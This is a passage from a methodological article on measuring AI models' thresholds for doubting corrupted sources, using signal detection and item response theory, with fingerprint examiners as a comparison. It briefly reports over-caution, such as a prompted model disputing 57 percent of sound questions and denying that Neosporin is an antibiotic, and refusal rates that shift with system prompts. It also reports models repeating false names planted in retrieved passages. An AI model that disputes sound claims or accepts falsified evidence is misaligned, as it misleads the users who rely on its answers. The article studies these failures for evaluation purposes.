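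Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, stated the required confidence directly, in the form that Kalai and colleagues propose, so that models did not have to convert a penalty into a confidence level. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 questions. At a required confidence of 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91 percent. With that line in place, increasing the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

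Other wordings of the same rule produced abstention rates from 9 to 35 percent. Telling the models they could abstain, without naming a threshold, produced a rate of 55 percent. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the wording rather than the stakes.

Abstention has little room to rise near the ceiling, but it also failed to rise without the extra line, falling by 5.5 points. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain every failure either. When Moon told Qwen3-14B how likely an answer was to be right, the model took substantial account of the required confidence. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent increased abstention by only 3.4 points.

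GPT-4o did respond to stated levels in the fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' study, and the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did too. The response evidently depends on both the model and the prompt. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced less than 5 percent abstention in Gemma 3 27B until the stated level reached 80 percent. Kumaran and colleagues wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept one that made Gemma always abstain at a level of 100 percent. That choice was sensible for studying how confidence drives abstention, but it would bias an estimate of how often Gemma abstains in ordinary use.

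A test should therefore vary the penalty and the wording separately. If a model ignores the penalty, the researcher can ask it to rate how likely the source is to be corrupted, then apply the cut-off outside the model. The researcher needs to calibrate these ratings on similar sources, because a cut-off that Moon calibrated on one set of questions sometimes did worse on another set than always abstaining.

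### Instructions to be careful

A system prompt, which a developer places before the user's request, can set a general policy such as helpfulness or caution. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared eight types of system prompt, but they measured refusals of unsafe requests, not doubts about sources. The criterion c averaged 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in every model. Average d′ varied less consistently. It differed significantly between only a few types of prompt, such as those about answering (2.46) and those about evidence (2.25).

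At a d′ of 2.36, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals from about 73 to 81 percent of unsafe requests, and from 4 to 7 percent of safe ones. More specific instructions had a similar effect. Average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.36 with explicit prompts that included a default for doubtful cases, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41). The three frontier models in the study were tested on only about 30 requests each, so these averages mostly describe open models.

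Wagner found a much larger shift when the prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions in users' questions. The model disputed none of 120 questions with a false assumption under an ordinary prompt. With the new prompt, it disputed 74 percent of them, but also 57 percent of 120 sound questions. For example, it denied that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. These rates give a d′ of only 0.47 and a c of −0.41. Qwen2.5-7B disputed 76 percent of the false assumptions and 78 percent of the sound questions, which gives a d′ of about zero.

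Wagner improved on this by using the new prompt only for the 35 percent of questions that a probe scored as most suspicious. Llama then disputed 42 percent of the false assumptions and 14 percent of the sound questions, for a d′ of 0.88. The probe supplied information that the instruction could not. An instruction to look for errors needs testing on sound material before anyone concludes that it helps, as does the checklist that Pradhan and Goley gave their models.

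Instructions can also address the wrong problem, such as missing evidence when the evidence is false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, the prompt told three small models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When none of the five passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 3 percent of the questions. The study then replaced the answer in one passage with a false one, such as "Anne Archer" for the singer Tami Lynn, while the other four passages still lacked the answer. The models answered 41.6 percent of the questions, and 63 percent of those answers repeated the false name or number.

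The models were instructed to judge whether the passages were sufficient, and the altered passage appeared to be. Asking the models to reason first made little difference. Having them compare the result with their own answer from memory reduced the rate to 13.3 percent, but it also discarded many correct answers. So a model that reliably abstains when a page is missing may still accept a page with false figures, and missing pages and false figures need separate curves.

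### Earlier text in the conversation

Text unrelated to the source can also move the criterion. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models check worked solutions to mathematics problems. Some conversations already contained an exchange in which the model audited and repaired a different solution. Comparison conversations instead contained an equally long exchange about something other than auditing.

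The audit-and-repair episode reduced false alarms relative to that exchange in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The following table compares the episode with no earlier text for one wording. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the study's rates.

| Model | False alarms | Errors detected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
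| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

The criterion (c) rose in all 15 combinations, significantly in 13 of them after correction for multiple tests. No change in sensitivity (d′) was significant. Sensitivity may still have changed, because the estimates of d′ rose in 13 combinations and their standard errors were twice as large as those of c.

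All three models had reported errors too readily, so the shift brought them closer to neutral. One of the researchers checked 50 false alarms by hand and found that 41 were simply wrong. The same shift would have made a model that already overlooked many errors worse. The researchers had also selected models that responded to how a prompt framed the task. In Gemma-4-31B, which they had excluded, the same episode increased false alarms by 1.6 points.

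A conversation's tone doesn't explain the result. If a critical tone carried over, episodes in which an error was found should have led to more false alarms than ordinary episodes, but in Ministral they led to fewer with all five wordings. The effect also persisted when the two Qwen models reasoned before answering, although reasoning by itself cut their false alarms to about 6 percent. Reasoning effort is therefore another setting to keep fixed.

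A claim made earlier in the conversation can also change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) placed a claim about the answer in the conversation before models saw the evidence. When the claim came as a confident reply from the assistant and the evidence was neutral, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 points. When an insistent user made the claim, the rate rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so that request may have caused the rise. The study counted abstentions, which can't separate a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion.

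For most tests of doubt, testers should therefore give the model each report in a new conversation. To measure how a model behaves after an hour of auditing, they can deliberately include the earlier audits and use an equally long conversation about something else as a control.

### Settings to report

Every reported threshold should come with these settings:

| Setting | What to state | In the experiment |
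|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, dates of the calls, temperature and reasoning effort | Fix |
| Prompts | Full system and user prompts, and how the researchers chose them | Try several wordings |
| Task | Whether the model uses the source or audits it | Fix |
| Possible replies | Whether the prompt names objecting, warning or abstaining as an option | Fix |
| Odds | The true share of corrupted sources and any share stated in the prompt | Fix the true share, vary the stated one |
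| Reliability | The source's stated origin and any label or warning | Fix |
| Penalties | The stated costs of misses and false alarms, or "none stated" | Vary |
| Earlier text | Everything that precedes the source | Use a new conversation each time |
| Prior knowledge | How often the model can answer without the source | Measure separately |
| Kind of defect | Missing, irrelevant, contradictory or false evidence | Fit separate curves |
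| Scoring | The lowest level that counts as an objection | Fix |
| Clean sources | Their number and the false-alarm floor | Include under every condition |

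## Testing whether models share a threshold

After fixing the prompt, the scoring and the other settings, a researcher can give several models the same corrupted reports. Models with the same average threshold may still disagree about individual reports, so comparing averages is not enough. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, can reveal these differences because it estimates the traits of the respondents and the properties of the questions together.

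### One trait for each model

In an exam, the respondents are pupils and the items are questions. Here the respondents are models, the items are corrupted sources, and the response of interest is an objection. The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, which gives each model m a trait θ_m and each source i a difficulty b_i:

logit P(object) = θ_m − b_i

The logit is the log-odds, so a logit of 0 means a probability of 50 percent, 1 means 73 percent and −1 means 27 percent. A model with a θ of 1 objects to a source of difficulty 0 in 73 percent of cases and to a source of difficulty 2 in 27 percent.

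The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a_i for each source:

logit P(object) = a_i(θ_m − b_i)

If a source has a discrimination of 3, a model half a unit above the source's difficulty objects 82 percent of the time, and a model half a unit below it objects 18 percent of the time. If the discrimination is 0.2, the rates are 52 and 48 percent, so responses to the source do little to distinguish the two models.

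In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted such models to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 prompts. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight, and the fitted discrimination values differed roughly tenfold within each benchmark. The one-parameter model still had the better BIC on seven of the benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to the BIC's heavy penalty for extra parameters.

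Both versions assume that all sources put the models in the same order. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even in the two-parameter model, a respondent with a higher trait has a higher predicted probability of success on every item. To test whether the order is consistent, a researcher therefore has to add a term that allows it to differ between sources.

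### Why clean sources call for a second trait

If all the items are corrupted, the model with the highest θ is the one that objects most often, and a model that objects to everything gets a θ of infinity. Clean sources make it possible to separate two traits:

clean source: logit P(object) = r_m − b_i

corrupted source: logit P(object) = r_m + q_m − b_i

Here r_m is the model's readiness to object and q_m is how much corruption raises its log-odds of objecting. The reluctant and eager models from the first section show the difference, if all sources have a difficulty of 0:

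| Model | Objects to corrupted | Objects to clean | θ from corrupted sources alone | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 50% | 5% | 0 | −2.94 | 2.94 |
| Eager | 95% | 50% | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 |

The eager model's higher θ comes entirely from its readiness to object.

Safety benchmarks show the same trade-off. In data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that did better on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A plain average of the three scores therefore mixes opposing tendencies. Across all eight benchmarks, a single trait explained 47 percent of the variance in the models' scores, and three explained 77 percent.

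A different solution is to let a trait be too high as well as too low. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the probability of a right response as

P = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

where σ is the logistic function, b_l and b_u are the limits of an ideal band, and A scales the peak to 1. They applied it to tendencies such as risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks.

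Suppose θ measures how suspicious a model is. To handle a corrupted source correctly, the model only needs a θ above some lower limit, and to handle a clean source correctly, it only needs a θ below some upper limit. A band with both limits is useful when the right reply falls between two wrong ones. For example, if a table has two wrong subtotals, the right reply points them out and still calculates the margin from the individual rows. A model that is too trusting leaves out the warning, and one that is too suspicious leaves out the margin.

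### A model for graded doses

A researcher could treat a report with 10 percent of its figures altered and the same report with 40 percent altered as two unrelated items. That would discard the known difference between them. It is better to put the dose x into the equation:

logit P(object) = s_m(x − τ_m − δ_i)

The slope s_m describes how steeply a model's objections rise. τ_m is the model's threshold on an average document, and δ_i is the shift for document i, so the model's threshold on that document is τ_m + δ_i.

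Suppose a model has a threshold τ of 30 percent and a slope of 0.2. In one long report, the figures that contradict each other are many pages apart, and δ is +15. This raises the model's threshold to 45 percent, so at a dose of 40 percent it objects 27 percent of the time. In a one-page summary with a δ of −15, the threshold falls to 15 percent, and the model objects 99 percent of the time at the same dose.

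Ordinary IRT scales have no natural unit. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that shifting and stretching all the traits leaves every prediction unchanged if the item parameters change to match. Here τ_m is measured in the same unit as the dose, the percentage of figures altered, so the researcher only has to set the average δ_i to zero.

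The equation still needs a false-alarm floor and a lapse rate for each model, as in the ordinary objection curve:

P(object) = γ_m + (1 − γ_m − λ_m) × σ(s_m(x − τ_m − δ_i))

With these included, τ_m is the transition point, and clean documents determine γ_m.

So far, each document shifts every model's threshold by the same amount. To allow the shift to differ between models, the researcher adds an interaction term η_mi, so that model m's threshold on document i is τ_m + δ_i + η_mi. The models share a threshold if τ_m varies little between them. Their order is consistent across documents if η_mi varies little compared with τ_m.

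A mixed model, which treats models and documents as samples from larger populations, can estimate these variances. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) provides code for this with numerical ratings. For objections, the researcher can either fit a curve to each combination of model and document and then analyse the resulting thresholds, or fit everything at once with Bayesian software. Each combination needs repeated calls, because otherwise random variation between runs is counted as part of the interaction.

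### What a small share for models means

Suppose the thresholds average 30 percent of figures altered and vary as follows:

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models (τ_m) | 16 | 4 points | 5% |
| Documents (δ_i) | 225 | 15 points | 66% |
| Interaction (η_mi) | 100 | 10 points | 29% |

The average thresholds of two randomly chosen models differ by about 4.5 points, while those of two randomly chosen documents differ by about 17 points. Knowing the document is therefore more useful than knowing the model for predicting when an objection will come.

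The models still disagree about individual reports. Two models' thresholds for the same report differ by about 12 points on average. A model whose average threshold is 4 points lower than another's will still object later than the other on 39 percent of reports.

A share of 5 percent also doesn't mean that the differences between models are too small to measure. The reliability of a ranking based on n documents, which psychologists call the generalizability coefficient, is

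16 ÷ (16 + 100/n)

This is 0.14 for one document, 0.62 for ten and 0.94 for a hundred.

The models' share of the variance depends on which documents the researcher picks. If the documents were all similar, with a variance of 9 instead of 225, the share would rise to 13 percent without any change in the models. The standard deviation across models would still be 4 points, so a study should report it along with the share. The threshold that models share may also be wrong. If doubt becomes warranted at 10 percent, for example, nearly all of these models are too trusting.

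Estimation error can make identical models look different. With 20 documents, the interaction alone would give the models' average thresholds a standard deviation of 2.2 points. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) warns that a variance share means little without knowing what the same method returns when there is no effect. The researcher can estimate this baseline by simulating models with the same τ and running the analysis on them.

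### Variance shares in existing results

This calculation can be done roughly with objection rates instead of thresholds. In the study by Pradhan and Goley, six models reviewed three claims with impossible statistics. Differences between claims account for about 85 percent of the variance in how often the models named the specific flaw, and the interaction between models and claims accounts for 15 percent. The estimated variance between models is zero. Much of the interaction comes from GPT-5.4's low rate on the disease correlation.

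Yang and Wang's engineering problems give a very different result. Each of their 12 models rejected from 0 to 20 of the 20 impossible beams and from 5 to 18 of the 18 impossible turbine disks. By the same calculation, differences between models account for 40 percent of the variance, the type of problem for 13 percent, and the interaction between the two for 47 percent. The correlation between a model's rejection rates on beams and disks is only 0.53. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, rejected 2 of the beams but 17 of the disks.

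Both sets of shares are very uncertain because they come from only two or three kinds of material, and they don't account for false alarms. But they show that whether models appear to share a threshold depends heavily on the material. Six models can look interchangeable on one set of corrupted claims, while the models in another test differ widely.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) breaks down the variance in safety scores from five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that runs a model). The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59 percent of it. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. It would rise to an estimated 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds.

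More documents cannot compensate for using a single prompt. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) analysed a measurement based on models' internal activations, with the items placed inside 36 different wrapper texts. The model accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance. With one wrapper and one sample of items, the coefficient was 0.018. An unlimited number of items would raise it to 0.021, while an unlimited number of wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

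Thresholds are probably less affected, but the same principle applies. If the interaction between models and prompts in the invented example had a variance of 25, the reliability of a ranking based on one prompt could not exceed 16 ÷ (16 + 25), or 0.39, however many documents the models read. With five prompts, the limit would be 0.76.

### Finding out where models disagree

A large interaction raises the question of which documents are responsible. Luo and colleagues answer such questions with a map on which every model and every item has a position:

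logit P(correct) = θ_m + β_i − distance between m and i

Here β_i is the item's easiness. If θ_m + β_i is 2, a model answers correctly 73 percent of the time at a distance of 1 and 27 percent of the time at a distance of 3.

One study mapped 1,348 language models and 5,761 reasoning questions. Two models with 70 billion parameters had total scores only seven correct answers apart, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. In one task, questions whose right answer was "Yes" formed a separate group from those whose right answer was "No", so some of the disagreement between models came from how well they did on questions with a particular right answer. Removing the estimated effect of these answer categories moved two models with scores 14 correct answers apart hundreds of ranks in opposite directions.

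Wrong sums and impossible dates might form separate groups on a map of corrupted reports, which would suggest that models differ in the kinds of defect they notice. If the reports instead grouped by the wording of the question or the order of the possible replies, part of the interaction would be an artefact of the test.

### Choosing documents for each model

IRT can also shorten a test. In the two-parameter model, the information that an item gives about a model is

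I = a_i² × P × (1 − P)

which is largest when P is one half. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this to pick questions one at a time. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of each question from the results of 102 language models. Their program then gave a new model the most informative question, updated its estimate of the model's ability and chose the next one. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, this predicted results on a related benchmark better than random selection, with a fiftieth of the questions.

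The advantage of choosing prompts adaptively may disappear in longer tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptively chosen prompts gave 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random ones on three benchmarks. With 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

In a test with graded doses, the program can choose the dose as well as the document. If its current estimate of τ_m is 30 percent and the next report has a δ of +15, the most informative dose is near 45 percent. This method works well for placing a new model on an existing scale, but it is poorly suited to testing whether models share a threshold, because each model sees different documents and doses, which makes the interaction hard to estimate. All models should read the same set in that test.

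Hofmann and colleagues also found that many questions with low discrimination were mislabelled. A corrupted report with discrimination near zero is worth checking too, since its altered figures may not contradict anything.

### Too few models, and too many relatives

A study of doubt in AI models may have only a dozen models from which to estimate item parameters, whereas exam boards have thousands of pupils. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in these parameters was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error required four times as many models.

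The spread between models is even harder to pin down. If the estimated standard deviation of their thresholds is 4 points, its 95 percent interval is:

| Number of models | Interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 to 25 points |
| 5 | 2.4 to 11.5 points |
| 12 | 2.8 to 6.8 points |
| 30 | 3.2 to 5.4 points |

These intervals assume normally distributed thresholds, measured without error. Real ones would be wider.

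Priors help estimate the item parameters. If a document splits a small group of models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit unless a prior keeps it plausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into halves, took the 25 best items in one half, and checked how much of those items' discrimination remained in the other. Priors raised the figure from 28 to 68 percent for one benchmark and from 38 to 76 percent for another.

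The models in a study are rarely independent. Moon's 12 versions are three training stages from each of four related recipes, and he notes that they are not a random sample of open models. In leaderboard data that Takayama and Shimizu analysed, models derived from Mistral formed a distinct branch. Counting many related models as separate data points can make models in general appear to agree.

A researcher can add a family effect to τ_m, repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time, and report the number of families as well as models. Models in the same family can still differ, so knowing a model's family doesn't replace measuring its threshold. For example, the two Mistral releases tested on FLIPACT had criteria on opposite sides of zero.

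Differences in model size can also look like differences in a trait. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the factors standard methods extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. The analysis should include size where developers publish it, because an apparent trait of suspicion may only reflect that larger models are better at arithmetic.

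### Repeated documents and flat curves

IRT usually assumes local independence, which means that once the traits and item parameters are known, one response doesn't help predict another. Testing the same report at several doses violates this assumption. If a model doesn't notice that two tables disagree at a dose of 20 percent, it may well miss the disagreement again at 40 percent. Treating 50 reports at six doses as 300 separate items would therefore overstate the precision of the estimates.

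The graded-dose model accounts for part of this, because all doses of a report share the same δ_i and η_mi. Starting a new conversation for every dose and resampling whole reports, as described earlier, also help. If there are plenty of reports, each model can receive each report at only one dose, with the doses rotated across reports.

Thresholds are also hard to estimate when a curve is almost flat. Software typically estimates a slope and an intercept, then divides the negative of the intercept by the slope to get the threshold. With an intercept of −1, a slope of 0.05 gives a threshold of 20 percent, while a slope of 0.001 gives 1,000 percent. Takayama and Shimizu had the same problem with item difficulties. In high-school mathematics, 121 of 270 questions had a slope of zero. They applied a weak ridge penalty, which discourages extreme estimates, and reported the median difficulty of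 the questions with positive slopes.

Some studies set a minimum slope. Dong and colleagues required a slope of at least 0.15 and a standard error of at most 2 before they treated a criterion as estimable. Of the 39 models without step-by-step reasoning, 27 met both requirements. These limits prevent absurd estimates, but a test of agreement should not simply discard the models that fail them. Suppose three models have thresholds of 20, 25 and 30 percent, and two others never object at any dose. Without those two, the standard deviation is 5 points and the models seem to agree. The analysis should include the two models and record their thresholds as "above the highest dose", which statistical software can treat as censored data.

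### The evidence so far

The rows below cover different behaviours, so they are not directly comparable. Pradhan and Goley tested false or mismatched evidence, as did Al Nazi and colleagues. Yang and Wang tested impossible specifications. The other studies measured related decisions, such as whether to abstain, refuse or act.

| Study | Same model, repeated | Same model, other material | Different models, same material |
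|---|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and Goley | Not compared here | GPT-5.4 named 100% of flaws in one claim, 20% in another | 95–100% for one claim, 20–97% for another |
| Al Nazi and colleagues | Not compared here | Not compared here | With all channels replaced, Phi-4 abstained on 18%, Gemini 2.0 on 81% |
| Yang and Wang | Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 beams, then 0 a day later | Opus 5 rejected 1 of 20 beams and 9 of 18 disks | 0 to 20 of 20 beams |
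| Liu and colleagues | Outcomes varied on 16% and 37% of flawed tasks | Opus 4.7 stopped in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the flaw | c from 0.01 to 0.85 |
| Dong and colleagues | Split-half reliability above 0.9 | Consistent across question types, but not across benchmarks | Criteria on both sides of zero |
| Moon | Contradictory decisions on up to 40% of questions | Cut-offs did not always transfer | Abstention from 5% to 70% |
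| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Median of 2.8% of responses changed on one benchmark | At least two separate traits | Models with matching traits still differed on about 1,000 items |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | Not compared here | Large model-by-benchmark interaction | Ranking had low reliability |

Models are often fairly repeatable on average, even when single responses vary. Dong and colleagues obtained nearly the same ranking of criteria from two halves of their questions. But in the contradictory decisions in Moon's study, a model declined a question at one required confidence and answered it at a higher one. A fixed confidence and a consistent cut-off could not produce that pattern. A service can also change while keeping the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one service's scored responses differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6 percent of items, compared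 with the 2 percent expected from resampling.

Thresholds transfer poorly from one kind of material to another. A model's criterion on FLIPACT poorly predicted its criterion on most other benchmarks, and its rejection of impossible beams only moderately predicted its rejection of impossible disks. A single number for a model's readiness to doubt would therefore be misleading without the material and prompt used to measure it.

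Models do not generally share a threshold. On the beams, several models rejected every flaw and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected none, a gap that sampling error cannot explain. Models can still agree on particular defects, as the six models Pradhan and Goley tested did on the impossibly narrow confidence interval.

It is less clear how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between models and how much from particular documents. We have found no study so far that fits the full graded-dose model to corrupted sources. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes IRT items that would test whether a model abstains appropriately and whether it can distinguish the evidence it received from its own inferences. Researchers have already used IRT to separate the tendencies of fingerprint examiners from the difficulty of the prints.

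## Human forensic examiners as a comparison

Fingerprint examiners regularly decide whether a smudged or partial print is good enough to rely on. Researchers have tested several hundred examiners on prints whose source the researchers knew. These studies show how much examiners agree about when evidence is too poor to use, and they offer ways to measure an examiner's caution separately from their skill.

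### Two decisions about a print

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, left at a crime scene, with an exemplar, a print taken from a known person. The examiner first looks at the latent print alone and decides whether it has enough detail for a comparison. If it does not, the examiner records "no value" and stops. Otherwise the examiner puts the prints side by side and reports an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or an inconclusive result.

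A "no value" decision resembles an objection to a source, because the examiner is judging the evidence itself. An inconclusive result is more like declining to answer from a source, because the examiner has accepted the print as usable but does not say whether the two prints match.

The parallel is limited because a smudged print has lost information without being falsified. Deciding that a print has "no value" is therefore closer to noticing a missing page in an annual report than to noticing a false figure.

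### How much detail an identification takes

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, studied where examiners draw the line between an identification and an inconclusive result. They assigned each of 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints from a pool of 320. In 231 of the 320 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. They chose pairs that varied in clarity, complexity and the number of matching minutiae, which are points where a ridge ends or splits. Examiners marked the features they saw, mapped how clear each area was, and recorded their decisions.

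Examiners' decisions changed at about seven minutiae. When examiners marked more than seven matching minutiae on a same-finger pair, most of them made an identification. Only 1 percent of identifications had fewer than seven. The "no value" decision also changed at about seven minutiae, counted in the latent print alone.

Ulery and colleagues then tried to predict 2,671 decisions on same-finger pairs from what the examiner had marked, leaving out wrong exclusions:

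| Information used | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predicts an identification) | 38.1% |
| Clarity of the matching area | 17.1% |
| Number of matching minutiae | 6.0% |
| Minutiae and clarity | 5.8% |
| Minutiae and which examiner it was | 3.0% |

Clarity alone predicts an examiner's decision fairly well, but it barely improves predictions that already use the minutiae count. The researchers presume that clarity affects which minutiae an examiner marks and has little effect after that.

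Examiners often disagreed about what they saw. Differences between pairs accounted for 65 percent of the variance in minutiae counts, and differences in examiners' tendencies to mark many or few minutiae accounted for 11 percent. The standard deviation between examiners was 2.8 minutiae, which is large given that most decisions changed between six and nine minutiae. Examiners disagreed about whether to make an identification on 61 percent of the same-finger pairs. The researchers had deliberately chosen many borderline pairs, so disagreement in ordinary casework is probably lower.

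These disagreements make the curve look flatter when it is plotted against a count other than the examiner's own. An identification becomes more likely than not at about seven minutiae, whoever does the counting. But the probability reaches 90 percent at 10 minutiae by the examiner's own count, 13 by the median count of all examiners, and 17 by one other examiner's count. On a logistic curve, the distance from 50 to 90 percent is ln 9, or about 2.2, times the width s, so the three widths are about 1.4, 2.7 and 4.6 minutiae. Errors in the recorded dose can flatten an objection curve in the same way and make a consistent model look erratic.

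However, an examiner's own count is not an independent measure of the evidence. Ten participants followed a rule requiring 12 matching minutiae for an identification, and they were much more likely to mark 12 than 11. The other participants were much more likely to mark 7 than 6. Yet the two groups made identifications at similar rates, 69 and 62 percent. Some examiners apparently decided first and then marked enough minutiae to support the decision. The errors a model lists after objecting to a report could have the same problem, so researchers should take the dose from their own log.

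### Separating skill from caution

*Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2019) applied item response theory to the FBI's 2011 Black Box study, in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs from a pool of 744. The paper used a Rasch model, with examiners as respondents and pairs as items, and found that raw scores can mislead. Examiners who got between 94 and 96 percent of their conclusions right differed considerably in estimated skill, partly because some had received harder pairs.

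This analysis treats inconclusive results as if they were missing at random. That is a doubtful assumption, since examiners presumably decline when they are unsure. Luby and colleagues therefore also used a response tree, which splits each response into a series of yes-or-no decisions:

1. Does the latent print have any value?
2. Does the pair contain enough information to go on?
3. Does it look more like a match or a non-match?
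4. Is the evidence strong enough to report that conclusion?

The last decision has separate versions for matches and non-matches. Each decision gets its own Rasch model. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If an examiner has a 90 percent chance of finding value, an 80 percent chance of finding enough information, a 90 percent chance of leaning towards a match and a 60 percent chance of committing to it, the probability of an identification is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 39 percent.

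Examiners differed most in how readily they called a print worthless and how readily they committed to a conclusion, and less in whether they leaned towards a match or a non-match. But decisions depended more on the pair of prints than on the examiner. For judgments of value, the estimates ranged from about −6 to 6 across examiners and from about −10 to 20 across pairs.

The tree can also identify unusually cautious decisions. Examiner 55 gave an inconclusive result for a pair of prints from different fingers. Based on this examiner's other decisions and other examiners' decisions on the pair, the model estimated a 78 percent probability of an exclusion and a 20 percent probability of that inconclusive result.

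A response tree would suit AI models too. To object to a false table, a model has to open it, notice the error and mention it. Suppose one model completes these steps with probabilities of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90, and another with 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90. Both object 51 percent of the time, but the first needs to open more tables and the second needs to notice more errors. Fitting such a tree requires logs that show which steps the model completed.

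Cultural consensus models are used to mark answers when there is no answer key. They estimate the key from the responses, while allowing for examiners who are unusually cautious or bold. Luby and colleagues used several to decide which pairs should count as "no value", "inconclusive" or "conclusive". Three consensus models and a response tree agreed on all but 48 of the 744 pairs.

For one pair, 13 examiners chose "no value", 13 chose an exclusion and only three said "inconclusive". Two of the consensus models gave "inconclusive" as the right answer because they place the three responses on one scale, with "inconclusive" in the middle. The tree, which does not need the responses to be in order, gave an exclusion. It also predicted individual responses better.

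Consensus among AI models is a risky standard for judging them. None of the models examined on the health log objected to a walking speed of 42 kilometres an hour, so an answer key based on their consensus would have marked silence as correct.

### What a lower criterion does to a match

An examiner who needs less evidence will identify more guilty people, but each identification will be weaker evidence of guilt. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) calculates how much weaker. Thompson fitted a signal detection model to the Black Box data, using how similar two prints look as the evidence. For prints from different fingers, similarity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For prints from the same finger, the mean is 3.52 and the standard deviation is 1.54. In the model, examiners reported an identification when similarity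 was above 2.97, an exclusion when it was below 1.21, and an inconclusive result when it was in between.

The value of an identification is its likelihood ratio, which is the share of same-finger pairs that examiners identify divided by the share of different-finger pairs that they identify. If Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a given point, the two shares are

same finger: 1 − Φ((2.97 − 3.52) ÷ 1.54) = 64.0%

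different fingers: 1 − Φ(2.97) = 0.149%

and the ratio is about 430. The last column below assumes that one in every 100 people compared with the print really left it.

| Criterion | True identifications | False identifications | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an identified person left the print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 64.0% | 0.15% | 430 | 81% |
| 2.75 | 69.1% | 0.30% | 232 | 70% |
| 2.00 | 83.8% | 2.28% | 37 | 27% |

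Thompson reports slightly different ratios of about 500, 250 and 39. In both versions, lowering the criterion by less than a quarter of a standard deviation roughly halves the value of an identification.

The same calculation applies to a model's objections. The reluctant, balanced and eager models from the first section have likelihood ratios of 10, 4 and 1.9. If 10 percent of reports are corrupted, an objection from the reluctant model is right 53 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the balanced model and 17 percent for the eager one. Users who must follow up every objection may therefore prefer the reluctant model, even though it misses half of the corrupted reports.

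Thompson also simulates a simple legal system. An eyewitness identifies 80 percent of guilty suspects and 30 percent of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the witness and the examiner identify the suspect. If the witness identifies the suspect but the examiner is inconclusive, the court convicts half the time. Lowering the two criteria from 3.00 and 1.25 to 2.00 and 0.25 raises the conviction rate from 62.4 to 74.4 percent for guilty suspects and from 1.6 to 6.3 percent for innocent ones.

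If only the criterion for identifications falls to 2.00, however, the model's false conviction rate rises to just 1.9 percent. Most of the additional false convictions come from the lower criterion for exclusions, which turns many exclusions of innocent people into inconclusive results. The harm done by an inconclusive result therefore depends on how the court treats it. Whether an AI model's vague warning does harm likewise depends on what its user does next.

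### Why examiners may differ in caution

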